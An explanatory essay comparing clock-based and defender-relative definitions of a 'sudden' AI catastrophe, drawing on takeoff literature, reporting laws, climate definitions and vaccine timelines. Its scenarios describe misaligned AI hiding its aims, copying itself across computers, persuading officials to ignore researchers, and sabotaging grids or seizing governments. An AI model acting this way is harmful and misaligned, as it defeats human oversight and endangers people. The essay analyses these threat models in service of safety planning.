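# Defining sudden AI catastrophe: by the clock or by how fast defenders can respond

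## What "sudden" means in accounts of AI catastrophe

In writing on AI risk, an AI catastrophe is a disaster caused by AI systems, on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Much of this writing concerns misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue ends people do not want. Such a catastrophe is often called "sudden", which can mean that it takes only minutes or days, or that it finishes before anybody can stop it. These meanings are easily confused. When defenders work at human speed, an event that takes minutes will usually also finish before they can stop it, so the difference rarely matters. It starts to matter once defenders use AI to respond faster than they could alone.

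### Takeover and disempowerment

In the more familiar story, one or more AI systems quickly reach a position from which nobody can dislodge them, perhaps after hiding their aims for a long time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) traces such accounts from a 2008 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to the 2025 scenario AI 2027.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a different account, in which no AI system has to betray anyone. AI labour becomes cheaper and better than human labour, and firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that don't. Labour's share of US GDP, now around 60%, drifts towards zero. People then have less to spend, so businesses have less reason to supply what they want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens, and companies use their growing wealth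 to push policy and opinion further in the same direction. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and they cannot regain that influence. The paper uses "misaligned" more broadly than usual, applying it to economies and states as well as AI systems when they stop giving people what they want.

Jedlička doubts that people would accept this passively. He objects that the feedback in gradual accounts always makes matters worse, with no organised opposition to slow or reverse the decline. The objection is fair, since a gradual process would give opponents years to organise, but it doesn't settle whether they would win. Kulveit and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that competitors displace whoever holds out and pressure in one part of society spreads to the others.

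The two accounts can also be combined. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as an accumulation of smaller disruptions that weakens a society "until a critical event triggers a catastrophe". The critical event might take an afternoon after twenty years of the weakening that made it fatal, so how long the catastrophe took depends on whether we count from the event or from the start of the weakening.

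### The speed of takeoff and the speed of harm

Most discussion of speed in this field concerns takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. This is separate from how fast AI does damage. Systems might improve over thirty years while regulators, newspapers and rival laboratories watch, and by the end run the power grid, the payment networks and much of the army's logistics. If they then turned on people, the attack could take a weekend, even though the takeoff was slow. A system might also become superintelligent within days and still need years of laboratory work before it could hurt anyone on a large scale.

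Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, divides the usual account into steps. A superintelligent agent comes to exist. It has or acquires the knowledge it needs, and uses that knowledge to gain control over things that matter. It then has the capacity to cause a catastrophe, which it misuses quickly, eventually or never. Acquiring knowledge and gaining control can each be fast (minutes to a couple of weeks) or slow (months to years). One route, which he calls a "disaster waiting to happen", needs no new science because the means of destruction already exist behind a narrow authorisation barrier.

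Luuk also simulated an agent that makes progress by testing hypotheses. Even an agent that always chose the best available test needed 902 units of time in a physical setting, compared with 9.4 in a digital one. This gap largely reflects his assumption that each physical test takes a hundred times as long as a digital one. Still, the simulation gives a worked example in which a highly intelligent agent would cause harm slowly.

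Speed is also distinct from other features of the story. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that a takeoff can be fast and still continue earlier trends, with no single group far ahead and no AI system rewriting itself.

### Bostrom's three speeds

The usual vocabulary for takeoff comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom measures takeoff from the point when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult in general intelligence to the point when it vastly exceeds the combined intelligence of humanity. He distinguishes three speeds and explains each by what people would have time to do.

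| Takeoff | Duration | What people have time to do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try different approaches in sequence, train experts, campaign, negotiate treaties, build new security systems |
| Moderate | Months or years | Turn existing systems to the new problem, with little time to analyse it, test answers or coordinate |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | At most, set off some simple action, probably one that somebody planned in advance |

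Someone who wants "sudden" to refer to the clock can claim Bostrom without strain. He gives durations, and he pins the human yardstick to the year 2014, even if individual people become more capable later. Better tools in the hands of defenders therefore move neither end of his measurement. His formula for the speed of takeoff points the same way:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

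Optimization power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. This account includes people's responses only to the extent that they slow the improvement itself, for example through regulation.

The difference between a takeoff of three days and one of thirty years matters to Bostrom entirely because of how long people need to train experts, negotiate treaties and mount campaigns. Those times depend on human institutions as he knew them. If a government could work out and agree a sound treaty in an afternoon, a takeoff of a few days would be much less frightening. He also grants that some actions might be possible towards the slower end of a fast takeoff, and compares them to opening the "nuclear suitcase" with which a president can order a strike. A defender who has prepared can do more in the same three days than one who hasn't.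 Bostrom's literal measure is clock time, but his reasons for measuring it depend on who is responding and how fast.

In *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Sarma (2017) also distinguishes takeoffs by how long they last. A "hard" takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, and a "soft" one perhaps many months or years. He writes that the distinction matters in practice because a soft takeoff may leave room for people to intervene if the first systems have serious flaws.

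Writers who measure takeoff speed by the clock disagree about which durations count as fast or slow. Bostrom classes a three-month takeoff as moderate. Cotton-Barratt and Ord class it as fast, since they count months, weeks or days as fast and begin the slow category at years. Luuk would call it slow. The endpoints of a takeoff are also poorly defined. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, says the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous.

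### Reacting and braking

Katja Grace starts instead with the time people need. She is the main author of *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a 2024 AI Impacts wiki entry written with Nathan Young and Josh Hart ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Her argument has four steps. AI may produce very rapid changes in technology and society. Faster change reduces people's control over what happens, because they need time to make better than random choices. Events could move so fast that people play a negligible part in them. If people have no continuing part in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by their own standards.

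She compares this to stopping a car. The car covers some distance while the driver reacts and some more while the brakes work. At 20 metres a second, a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels 30 metres before touching the pedal, so the car will hit an obstacle 25 metres away however good its brakes are.

The entry is a sketch, with no figures for how fast events would move or how fast people can react. Grace and her co-authors list objections to it themselves. One is that nobody knows how much deliberate steering contributes to a civilisation's survival. Another, which bears directly on the word "sudden", is that AI will probably speed up the detection of risks and the response to them, as well as the risks themselves.

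How much they improve depends on what the driver has to do. To react, an institution has to detect that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and act. Any of these steps can be the slow one.

Detection is slow when people check too rarely. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that yearly assessments will come too late to inform decisions if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. (Language models drafted most of that report for the research organisation RAND, and human researchers directed and checked the work.) Understanding takes longer when the evidence has several plausible explanations. For example, a strange login could belong to a contractor, a criminal or an AI system.

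The decision can take a long time even when the evidence is already available. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against COVID-19. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on emergency authorisation almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason was a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

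*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives two cases that differ in how easily defenders can act. A laboratory that catches an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can simply shut it down. But a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world may be very hard to remove, even if somebody notices quickly.

The four jobs don't have to happen in order. An operator may shut the system down before working out the cause, and engineers can plan a response in advance so that nobody has to decide during the emergency. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) describes how an airbag's control unit reads its sensors and decides whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. A driver can do nothing useful in that time, so the same crash is too fast for the driver but not for the airbag. Sandberg accordingly treats speeding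 up as a relation between events, in which one event now happens before another that it used to follow. Japan's earthquake warning system, another of his examples, stops trains before the shaking reaches them.

### Measuring the race

Four terms put this in numbers. *Harm time* runs from a stated starting point until nobody can prevent the damage any longer. *Response time* runs from the same starting point until a defender's action takes effect, and it includes detection, understanding, decision and action. Then:

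Speed ratio = harm time ÷ response time

Margin = harm time − response time

Suppose that misaligned AI systems begin sabotaging an electricity grid at noon on Monday, and that the damage can no longer be prevented after noon on Wednesday. The harm time is 48 hours. The grid's operator takes 10 hours to notice, 6 to understand the problem, 5 to decide and 3 to cut the systems off, for a response time of 24 hours. The speed ratio (harm time divided by response time) is 2 and the margin (harm time minus response time) is 24 hours, so the operator prevents the catastrophe. An operator that needed 60 hours would have a ratio of 0.8 and a margin of minus 12 hours, and the event would be sudden for that operator because the ratio is below 1.

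This is the *defender-indexed definition*, which calls an event sudden when it is complete before a stated defender could stop it. The *fixed-clock definition* calls an event sudden when it takes less than a set amount of time, whoever is defending. If that limit is 72 hours, the attack on the grid is sudden in both cases, even though one operator stops it with a day to spare.

The starting point affects the two definitions differently. If the systems had spent ten days quietly preparing and an investigator counts from the start of that period, harm time becomes 288 hours and the quicker operator's response time becomes 264. The ratio falls to about 1.09 but stays above 1, and the margin is still 24 hours, so the defender-indexed verdict does not change. The fixed-clock verdict changes to "not sudden" because 288 hours is well over the limit.

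The defender-indexed definition can cover long events. If it took thirty years for people to lose their influence and their institutions needed forty to react, the ratio would be 0.75 and the loss would count as sudden, though few English speakers would call it that.

Arguments about AI risk often leave definitions unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to analyze arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that speakers left about 40% of their definitional premises implicit. Agreeing on what "sudden" means would not end the dispute over extinction, which by their analysis comes mainly from different forecasts and causal beliefs. But one of those forecasts is how fast dangerous capabilities will arrive, which requires a way to measure speed. "Sudden" could describe how long the event takes, or how long it takes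 compared with the time defenders need to respond.

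## The case for a fixed clock

The simplest argument for defining "sudden" by the clock is that anyone can apply the definition. With a limit of 72 hours, a 48-hour attack on a power grid is sudden whether the grid is in Ohio or Kenya and whether the year is 2026 or 2040. Nobody needs to find out how many engineers the grid employed, how good their software was, or whether the night manager could be reached.

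A fixed clock lets people compare events across decades. If the typical attack on a grid took forty days in the 2020s and two days in the 2030s, people who plan for such attacks would want to know. A count of attacks lasting under 72 hours would show the change, even if defenders had become faster at the same rate.

A fixed clock also requires less guesswork after the event. When an attack finishes before its victims can stop it, nobody observes how long stopping it would have taken. An investigator who wants the speed ratio (harm time divided by response time) therefore has to estimate the response time in the worst cases, and the institution that failed has an interest in a low estimate. With a fixed clock, the investigator needs to know only when the event began and ended, and can often read those times from logs.

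Institutions also change for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. A ministry might buy better monitoring software in March and lose its best analysts in June. If suddenness depends on how fast the ministry can respond, the same attack could be sudden in February, not sudden in April and sudden again in July. It would keep the same label all year under a fixed clock.

### Thresholds in use

Writers on AI have proposed several clocks, but most time something other than harm. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines an AI that reaches superintelligence "on a timescale of weeks or less" once its self-improvement becomes self-sustaining. He is discussing first movers, and a few weeks matter there because no rival AI catches up in that time.

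Yudkowsky did not think his wider argument depended on that limit. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a blog post from the same year, he wrote that a rise taking two years would serve the argument as well as one taking a week. He was measuring time in computer operations. A processor running at two billion cycles a second performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations in a week and about 10<sup>19</sup> in a century. He considered that whole range narrow, although the difference between a week and a century is large for people waiting for the outcome.

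Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test based on economic growth in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. The four-year period has to come first because almost any four-year period containing the one-year doubling would otherwise pass the test.

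People can check this test against published figures, and *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* mentions that the forecasting site Metaculus has used it for a question. AI Impacts applied the idea to economic history and found a probable abrupt acceleration around the beginning of agriculture, in about 9000 BC, though records for that period are sparse. A later candidate narrowly failed. World output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before, but it had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200. AI Impacts kept Christiano's ratio of four to one but let the periods stretch to centuries. A literal limit of four years would have been useless for the Middle Ages, which somewhat weakens the claim that clock thresholds work equally well in every era.

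Christiano's test also measures growth rather than harm, and harm can be sudden even when growth is not. Yudkowsky told him that he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everybody died within three seconds. He was willing to count an AI consuming the solar system as the first one-year doubling, which would make the takeoff fast. If that doesn't count as economic output, neither a four-year nor a one-year doubling ever happens, and the test can't classify the takeoff. Output could also double over four years as AI spread through the economy, making the takeoff slow by Christiano's test, and AI systems could then seize the power grid and the government in an afternoon.

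*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* adds that the test can be misleading about the technology too. AI might improve steadily for years while remaining too small a part of the economy to affect total output much. Growth would then jump when AI became large enough to matter, even without an abrupt advance in the laboratories.

Luuk's limits come closer to timing harm, because he applies them to the steps leading to a catastrophe. He times each step separately, and a fast step can take up to a couple of weeks. An AI system could therefore spend two weeks learning what it needed, two gaining control and two using that control, and the catastrophe would still count as fast after six weeks. A step that took three weeks would be neither fast nor slow, since his slow steps take months to years.

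### Why physical tests take time

In Luuk's simulation, even an agent that chose tests perfectly was far slower in a physical setting than in a digital one. This is a reason to track clock time separately from intelligence.

The agent has a list of 100 yes-or-no entries, each representing a hypothesis about the world, and a score that represents its capability. Changing an entry can raise or lower the score, and the size of the effect depends on the state of several other entries. The agent is searching for changes that raise the score. In the digital and physical settings it starts out knowing 10 of the 100 entries, and Luuk hides the rest among 900 dummy hypotheses that do nothing. Some hypotheses also have prerequisites, as a chemist can't test a refinement of a reaction before discovering the reaction. Each round then goes as follows:

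1. The agent lists the untested hypotheses whose prerequisites it has already confirmed.
2. It chooses one. With probability β it picks the hypothesis that would raise the score most, and otherwise it picks at random.
3. It pays for the test in time, whatever the result. A digital test costs 1 unit and a physical test costs 100.
4. If the score rises, the agent keeps the change, which may open up further hypotheses. If not, it has lost the time.

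The probability β stands for intelligence. It is 0.1 for what Luuk calls a regular agent, 0.9 for a superintelligent one and 1 for the perfect chooser. An agent with a higher β picks better tests, but each test takes just as long because, Luuk argues, intelligence does not speed up physical processes. In drug development, for example, making a compound takes days to weeks, testing it for toxicity takes weeks to months, and clinical trials take years.

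The floor exists because even the perfect chooser, which wastes almost no tests, still has to run the useful ones. Dividing its total time by the time each test takes gives about nine tests in both settings (902 ÷ 100 and 9.4 ÷ 1). Intelligence can remove wasted tests, but not these nine. The settings differ mainly in how long a test takes, though the physical one also has more entries that affect one another.

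Luuk then added authorization delays, which stand for safeguards such as approval by two people or a compulsory waiting period. He placed them on ten hypotheses that many others depended on. Testing one of these took 20 times as long as usual in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one. The average times, in simulated units, were:

| Setting | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Regular ÷ superintelligent |
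|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Without delays, the superintelligent agent is nearly nine times as fast as the regular one in both settings. Luuk derives a ceiling for this advantage. If r is the share of available hypotheses that would raise the score, and that share stays constant, then:

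Advantage = (0.9 + 0.1r) ÷ (0.1 + 0.9r)

The advantage approaches 9 when almost nothing works (r close to zero) and disappears when everything works (r = 1), because a random choice is then as good as a clever one. Comparing the agents only with each other therefore shows little difference between the digital and physical settings, even though the superintelligent agent takes about 93 times as long in the physical one, which matters a good deal to anyone hoping to intervene.

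The delays cut the faster agent's digital advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8. They added fairly similar amounts of time for both agents, 41 units for the superintelligent agent and about 56 for the regular one, but the superintelligent agent would otherwise have finished in 10.5. Luuk concludes that such safeguards slow superintelligent agents disproportionately, which is right if we measure the advantage as a ratio. But the superintelligent agent's lead in time grew from about 80 units to about 95.

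Luuk says his model illustrates the consequences of his assumptions and is not an empirical model of deployed systems, so its results don't measure how long AI systems take to do anything. He set a physical test at 100 units of time, but a unit has no fixed length. If each test takes a day, nine tests take nine days, which is fast by his own definition, but if each takes a month, they take nine months. The simulation therefore can't show on its own that physical harm is slow, because that depends on how long real experiments take.

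Real experiments might also get shorter. Luuk assumes that each test takes a fixed amount of time, but acknowledges that a better instrument could speed up every later test. An AI system with access to many laboratories could also run tests in parallel, though he replies that a test that depends on an earlier result would still have to wait for it. An AI system that already knew enough to cause a catastrophe might not need to run any experiments.

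### Deadlines in law

Legislators already use fixed clocks for AI incidents, although they use them to set reporting deadlines. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of the bill. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes a similar duty. Developers have 72 hours to report in New York and 15 days in California, according to *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, the law firm Fisher Phillips' summary of the RAISE Act as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025.

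New York amended its act in March 2026, narrowing the definition of covered developers and reducing the penalties, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The official text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has an effective date of January 1, 2027.

Fixed deadlines work well here because an official can check whether a company met one without judging how capable the company is. Large and small laboratories get the same number of hours, and neither can use busy staff as an excuse.

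But the starting point still depends on the company. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes the New York requirement, under which the 72 hours run from the determination that a critical safety incident has occurred. Suppose two developers suffer identical incidents on the first of the month. One recognises the problem the next day and reports it on the fifth, while the other spends three weeks deciding whether it has a problem and reports on the twenty-fifth. Both have met the deadline. Starting the clock at the incident would remove this difference, but the deadline could then pass before the slower developer knew there was anything to report.

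New York's deadline was also negotiated. Fisher Phillips describes it as one of the most contentious points, and eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports that Hochul's first proposals would have extended it from 72 hours to 15 days. Industry groups pushed hard for her changes, but the final compromise kept the 72 hours. A legislature can settle a number by bargaining because everybody then has to follow it, but nobody has to follow a proposed definition of "sudden", so whoever proposes one has to explain why the limit should be three days and not fifteen.

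California's reports may not help outsiders measure how fast incidents unfold, because the statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, exempts the reports from the state's Public Records Act. A fixed clock makes an event's speed easy to check, but only for people who can see the records.

### The same three days

Suppose a misaligned AI system attacks a bank and a small town's water company, and each attack takes 70 hours to do irreversible damage. The bank can cut off the system's access in an hour. The water company needs 100 hours because its only qualified engineer is away. Both attacks count as sudden under a 72-hour limit. But the bank has a speed ratio of 70 and loses very little, while the water company has a ratio of 0.7 and the town loses its water supply. The fixed-clock label is accurate in both cases, but it leaves out whether the defenders can respond in time, which is what the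 residents would most like to know.

Readers of Yudkowsky's blog post ran into the same difficulty in 2008. One commenter replied that if a two-year rise became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy the AI. Another answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unheard of. Both accepted the two years for the sake of argument, but they disagreed about what other people would notice in that time and whether those people could act on it.

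The choice of limit also needs justifying, because a 72-hour limit counts an attack that takes 71 hours as sudden but not one that takes 73. The obvious justification is that defenders usually need about 72 hours to respond. Bostrom explains his takeoff speeds in a similar way, by what people would have time to do. But if that is the reason for the limit, the fixed clock still depends on how fast defenders can respond, and the limit will be wrong once they become faster or slower.

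Speed limits for cars suggest a partial answer. A limit of 30 miles an hour applies to both racing drivers and nervous beginners, and the police can enforce it without testing anyone's reflexes. The officials who chose it presumably had ordinary drivers in mind. Someone could set a threshold for AI catastrophes in the same way, by estimating how long a typical government takes to respond and then keeping that number for several years. The drawback is that the threshold would go out of date, as a speed limit based on 1920s brakes would have.

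A time limit might also be based on how quickly different harms usually happen. If digital attacks usually took hours and physical ones usually took months, a limit of two weeks would separate them without reference to defenders. Luuk's categories work roughly like this. The gap would narrow if automated laboratories made experiments much faster, and nobody yet has a record of AI catastrophes to check whether the gap exists.

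The best reply to the example of the bank and the water company is to record the harm time first and compare it with each defender's response time afterwards. If the harm time is 70 hours, the bank can divide that by its one hour and the water company by its hundred. If the water company later installs a system that can cut off an intruder in five hours, it can calculate a new ratio of 14 without investigating the attack again. It couldn't do that if the investigator had recorded only that the attack was "sudden for the water company".

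This reply is convincing, but it is a better argument for recording times than for any particular threshold. Once "70 hours" is on record, the water company learns nothing more from the word "sudden."

Even recording the harm time can require a judgment about defenders. Harm time ends when nobody can prevent the damage any longer, and that moment may depend on what equipment the defenders have. Suppose an AI system destroys a grid's transformers over two days. On the third day, a country with spare transformers might still prevent a long blackout, while a country without them no longer could. An investigator can avoid some of this problem by recording when the first and last transformers failed and when hospitals ran out of generator fuel. Anyone who later learns what equipment a country had can then work out when it became unable to prevent the damage.

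## The case for measuring speed against the defenders

People care how long a catastrophe takes mainly because of what they could do in the meantime. Some writers who speak of calendar time also have this in mind. Joe Carlsmith, in a passage that AI Impacts quotes, worries that highly capable AI might follow soon after the first warning incidents. Researchers and officials would then have little time to act on what they had learned from those incidents.

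Vojtěch Kovařík makes the general argument in *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, a post that grew out of discussions at a 2019 summer programme run by the AI safety research institute MIRI. He accepts that people usually have more influence over a takeoff that takes longer, but describes exceptions. In one, researchers reach human-level AI by simulating human beings on computers, and the simulated people remain as committed to humanity as the originals. Humanity as a whole then works faster, so the passage to superintelligence might take only a few days by the clock and still be what he calls a "fully controlled takeoff".

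Kovařík's less exotic example is a world in which automation has made every computer scientist 100 times as effective as today. During a three-day takeoff, each of them could do work that would now take 300 days. He therefore proposes measuring a takeoff by how much AI alignment work humanity can do while it lasts. He suggests counting safety papers or adding up the economic output humans produce, though he calls both measures anecdotal.

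His proposal concerns takeoff, but the same reasoning applies to harm, and it leads almost to the speed ratio. Let T be the harm time in days, w the useful work that defenders do each day, and N the work they need to do to stop the event. If they work at a steady rate, their response time is N ÷ w, so:

Speed ratio = T ÷ (N ÷ w) = (T × w) ÷ N

Kovařík's measure corresponds to T × w, the work people can do in the time available. The speed ratio divides that by the work they need to do. If stopping a three-day event takes 150 days of work at today's pace, defenders working at that pace have a ratio of 0.02, and defenders working 100 times as fast have a ratio of 2.

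This assumes that all the work speeds up equally. If waiting for a court order takes 10 of the 150 days, and everything else becomes 100 times as fast, the response takes 11.4 days and the ratio falls to about 0.26. Decisions that people insist on making themselves could hold up a response in the same way.

A commenter on Kovařík's post raises two objections. The first is that people's capacity for work changes, sometimes dramatically in a crisis, as industrial output did in the Second World War, so a measure based on it would keep fluctuating. The second is that nobody knows how much work alignment requires, so nobody can tell whether a given amount is enough. The commenter agrees with Kovařík that people should measure what matters, but concludes that they should want more clock time.

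The second objection is more serious because it means that N is unknown, so nobody can calculate the ratio for a takeoff. N is easier to estimate for a narrower job that many institutions have done before, such as cutting an intruder off from a network. The fluctuation is less of a problem. If a wartime effort halves the time defenders need, the event has become easier to stop, and the measure should reflect that. More clock time is useful under either definition because it helps any given defender.

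What defenders can do also determines when the harm time ends. It ends at what *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* calls the "point of no return", the day when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That day could come years before any visible disaster. A misaligned AI system might only have to persuade officials to keep ignoring the few researchers who distrust it, because delay would then favor the system. Suppose it persuades them in a month, prepares for five years and attacks over a weekend. The harm time is one month, counted from the start of the persuasion, rather than five years or a weekend. The post adds that the point of no return will probably be an extended period, so any single date for it will be somewhat arbitrary.

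### Upgrades that arrive before the safeguards

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a similar comparison for the development of AI. They describe a possible mismatch in timing:

τ<sub>AI</sub> < τ<sub>response</sub>

Here τ<sub>AI</sub> is the typical time between consequential changes in AI capability reaching deployment, and τ<sub>response</sub> is the time people need to assess such changes and put an adequate response in place.

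They warn that this inequality does not show that safeguards fail, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour and developers can postpone deployment until they are ready. Suppose a company finishes an important upgrade every 30 days and a proper safety review takes 90. The inequality then holds whether or not the company waits for the reviews. If it releases each upgrade immediately, about three unreviewed upgrades are in use at any time. If it holds each one back for 90 days and runs the reviews in parallel, it still releases an upgrade every 30 days, but its customers never use an unreviewed one.

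The size of the changes matters as well as their frequency. Sienicki and Sienicki define a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control, and point out that slow responses don't necessarily widen it. Several small upgrades may require less new protection than one large one. A widening gap may also be tolerable for a while if the safeguards were stronger than needed at first, and a gap that never changes may have been too wide from the start. Nobody has a common scale for capability and control, so they treat subtracting control from capability as shorthand.

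The speed ratio needs similar caution because it applies only once an attack has begun and somebody has to react. If a bank has never given its AI system permission to move money, the system can't use that permission to empty the accounts in ten seconds, however slowly the staff notice the attempt. A ratio below 1 means that defenders can't rely on reacting, but they may still be able to prevent the attack.

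### Abrupt climates and flash floods

Climate scientists have used two meanings of "abrupt" for more than twenty years. *Introduction to Abrupt Changes in the Earth's Climate*, the opening chapter of a 2002 US National Research Council report, sets out both.

Under the physical definition, an abrupt change occurs when something pushes the climate over a threshold, and the climate then moves to a new state at its own pace, faster than whatever caused the change. The chapter illustrates this with a ball on a tilting track that has two hollows. After a gentle push on one arm of the track, the ball settles back where it was. A harder push sends it over the hump into the other hollow, where it stays after the pressure stops.

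Under the societal definition, an abrupt change "takes place so rapidly and unexpectedly that human or natural systems have difficulty adapting". The Council added this definition for policy and public discussion because many scientists think in geological time, while most people worry about shorter periods. A later US government report, *Abrupt Climate Change*, points out that the physical definition isn't limited to changes lasting between one and 100 years, the range with clear consequences for societies and ecosystems. Under the physical definition, a shift lasting a thousand years could qualify as abrupt if its cause took ten thousand.

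The societal definition is a precedent for the defender-indexed one because whether a change counts as sudden depends on who has to adapt to it. According to the chapter, owners can adjust many of their buildings and machines to a gradual change without much disruption, but ecosystems adapt less easily because they are long-lived and can't easily move. Fifty years of warming might therefore be manageable for a city's air conditioning but too fast for an old forest.

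The precedent is limited because the Council was not choosing between the two definitions that matter here. Its physical definition compares a change with its cause and sets no fixed time limit. Its societal definition also requires surprise, but an expected disaster can still be too fast to stop. A town might know for decades that a dam failure would drown it within ten minutes. Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *What defines "abrupt" climate change?* calls the Council's two definitions complementary, which suggests that a field can keep both if people say which one they mean.

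Floods are a better precedent for defining suddenness by the clock. According to the US National Weather Service, a flash flood begins within six hours of its cause, such as intense rain or a dam failure, although the threshold may vary around the country. The Glossary of Meteorology's entry *Flash flood* is looser, allowing anything from minutes to several hours after the rain. The weather company Cordulus also uses six hours in its glossary entry *Flash flood*, but adds that such floods can arrive with "little to no warning", though a vendor's description carries less authority than the official one.

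These six hours run from the cause of the flood to its start, the period when people could still get out of the way. Like the 72-hour limit in the case of the bank and the water company, the six-hour limit doesn't depend on how quickly a particular town can act. This is probably right for a public warning, because forecasters need one term that everyone recognises. A mayor deciding whether to buy sirens also needs the ratio, since sirens could save people even though the next flood will be just as fast.

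### A pandemic at three speeds

Vaccines against a new virus show how a faster defender changes whether a catastrophe counts as sudden. *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022) reports that the first COVID-19 vaccine received emergency authorization 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. The report's publisher, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), funds vaccine development and wants vaccines for future pandemics to be ready for initial authorization and large-scale manufacture within 100 days. The G7 and G20 have endorsed this goal.

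The following example is illustrative. Suppose scientists sequence a new virus when 100 people have caught it, and nobody can contain it after about 100 million have. Going from 100 to 100 million means multiplying by a million, which takes about 20 doublings (2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576). If the number of cases doubles every six days, the harm time is 20 × 6 = 120 days. Three possible pandemics then compare with the two vaccines as follows:

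| Cases double every | Harm time | Speed ratio, 326-day vaccine | Speed ratio, 100-day vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 60 days | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 6 days | 120 days | 0.37 | 1.20 |
| 20 days | 400 days | 1.23 | 4.00 |

Only the pandemic that doubles every six days stops being sudden when people have the faster vaccine. The fastest pandemic spreads too quickly for either vaccine, while the slowest leaves enough time for both. Under a fixed cutoff of 180 days, the two faster pandemics would be sudden and the slowest would not, whichever vaccine people had.

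Vaccine developers can also use the calculation to work out how fast they need to be. Since harm time is 20 times the doubling time, a 326-day vaccine is quick enough only if cases take more than 16.3 days to double. A 100-day vaccine lowers that limit to five days. CEPI estimates that combining the best existing methods would take 250 to 300 days. That would be an impressive improvement on 326 days, but it would not change any of the conclusions in the table.

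A real epidemic's doubling time changes because people stay at home, health workers trace contacts, and those who recover may become immune for a while. If distancing lengthened the doubling time from three days to six, the fastest pandemic would move into the middle row, and a 100-day vaccine would arrive in time. Defenders can therefore improve the ratio by slowing the harm as well as by speeding up their response.

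The ratio also depends on the starting point. CEPI's 2022 document counts the 100 days from recognition of a pandemic pathogen, while CEPI's *The need for speed* counts them from sequencing. The example counts both the harm and the response from sequencing. If officials took three weeks after sequencing to recognise the danger, and the 100 days started only then, the middle ratio would fall from 1.2 to 0.99.

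Most of the improvement from 326 days to 100 would come from work done before anybody had heard of the new virus. CEPI wants researchers to prepare prototype vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics. When an outbreak began, they would spend about five weeks adapting a prototype and eight weeks testing it, and regulators would need about one week to approve it for the people at highest risk. *Fast-Tracking Vaccine Manufacturing* gives the example of Rwanda, where health workers began receiving an investigational vaccine against Marburg virus within 10 days of an outbreak being declared in 2024, because a candidate already existed.

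Under CEPI's plan, regulators would save time by first approving the vaccine on evidence that it produces an immune response, before trials had shown that it prevents the disease. CEPI says the world should attempt this only with the right safeguards in place. If the vaccine turned out not to work, the pandemic would still count as sudden, because response time ends only when a defender's action takes effect.

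### After the authorization

An authorized vaccine does not protect anyone until people get it. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) dates the first dose outside a clinical trial to 8 December 2020, 332 days after the sequence was published. The Center for Health Security's *COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timeline* (2023) puts the 100-millionth dose at 31 January 2021, 386 days after the sequence, and the billionth at 24 April, 469 days after. A billion doses is only about one for every eight people on Earth.

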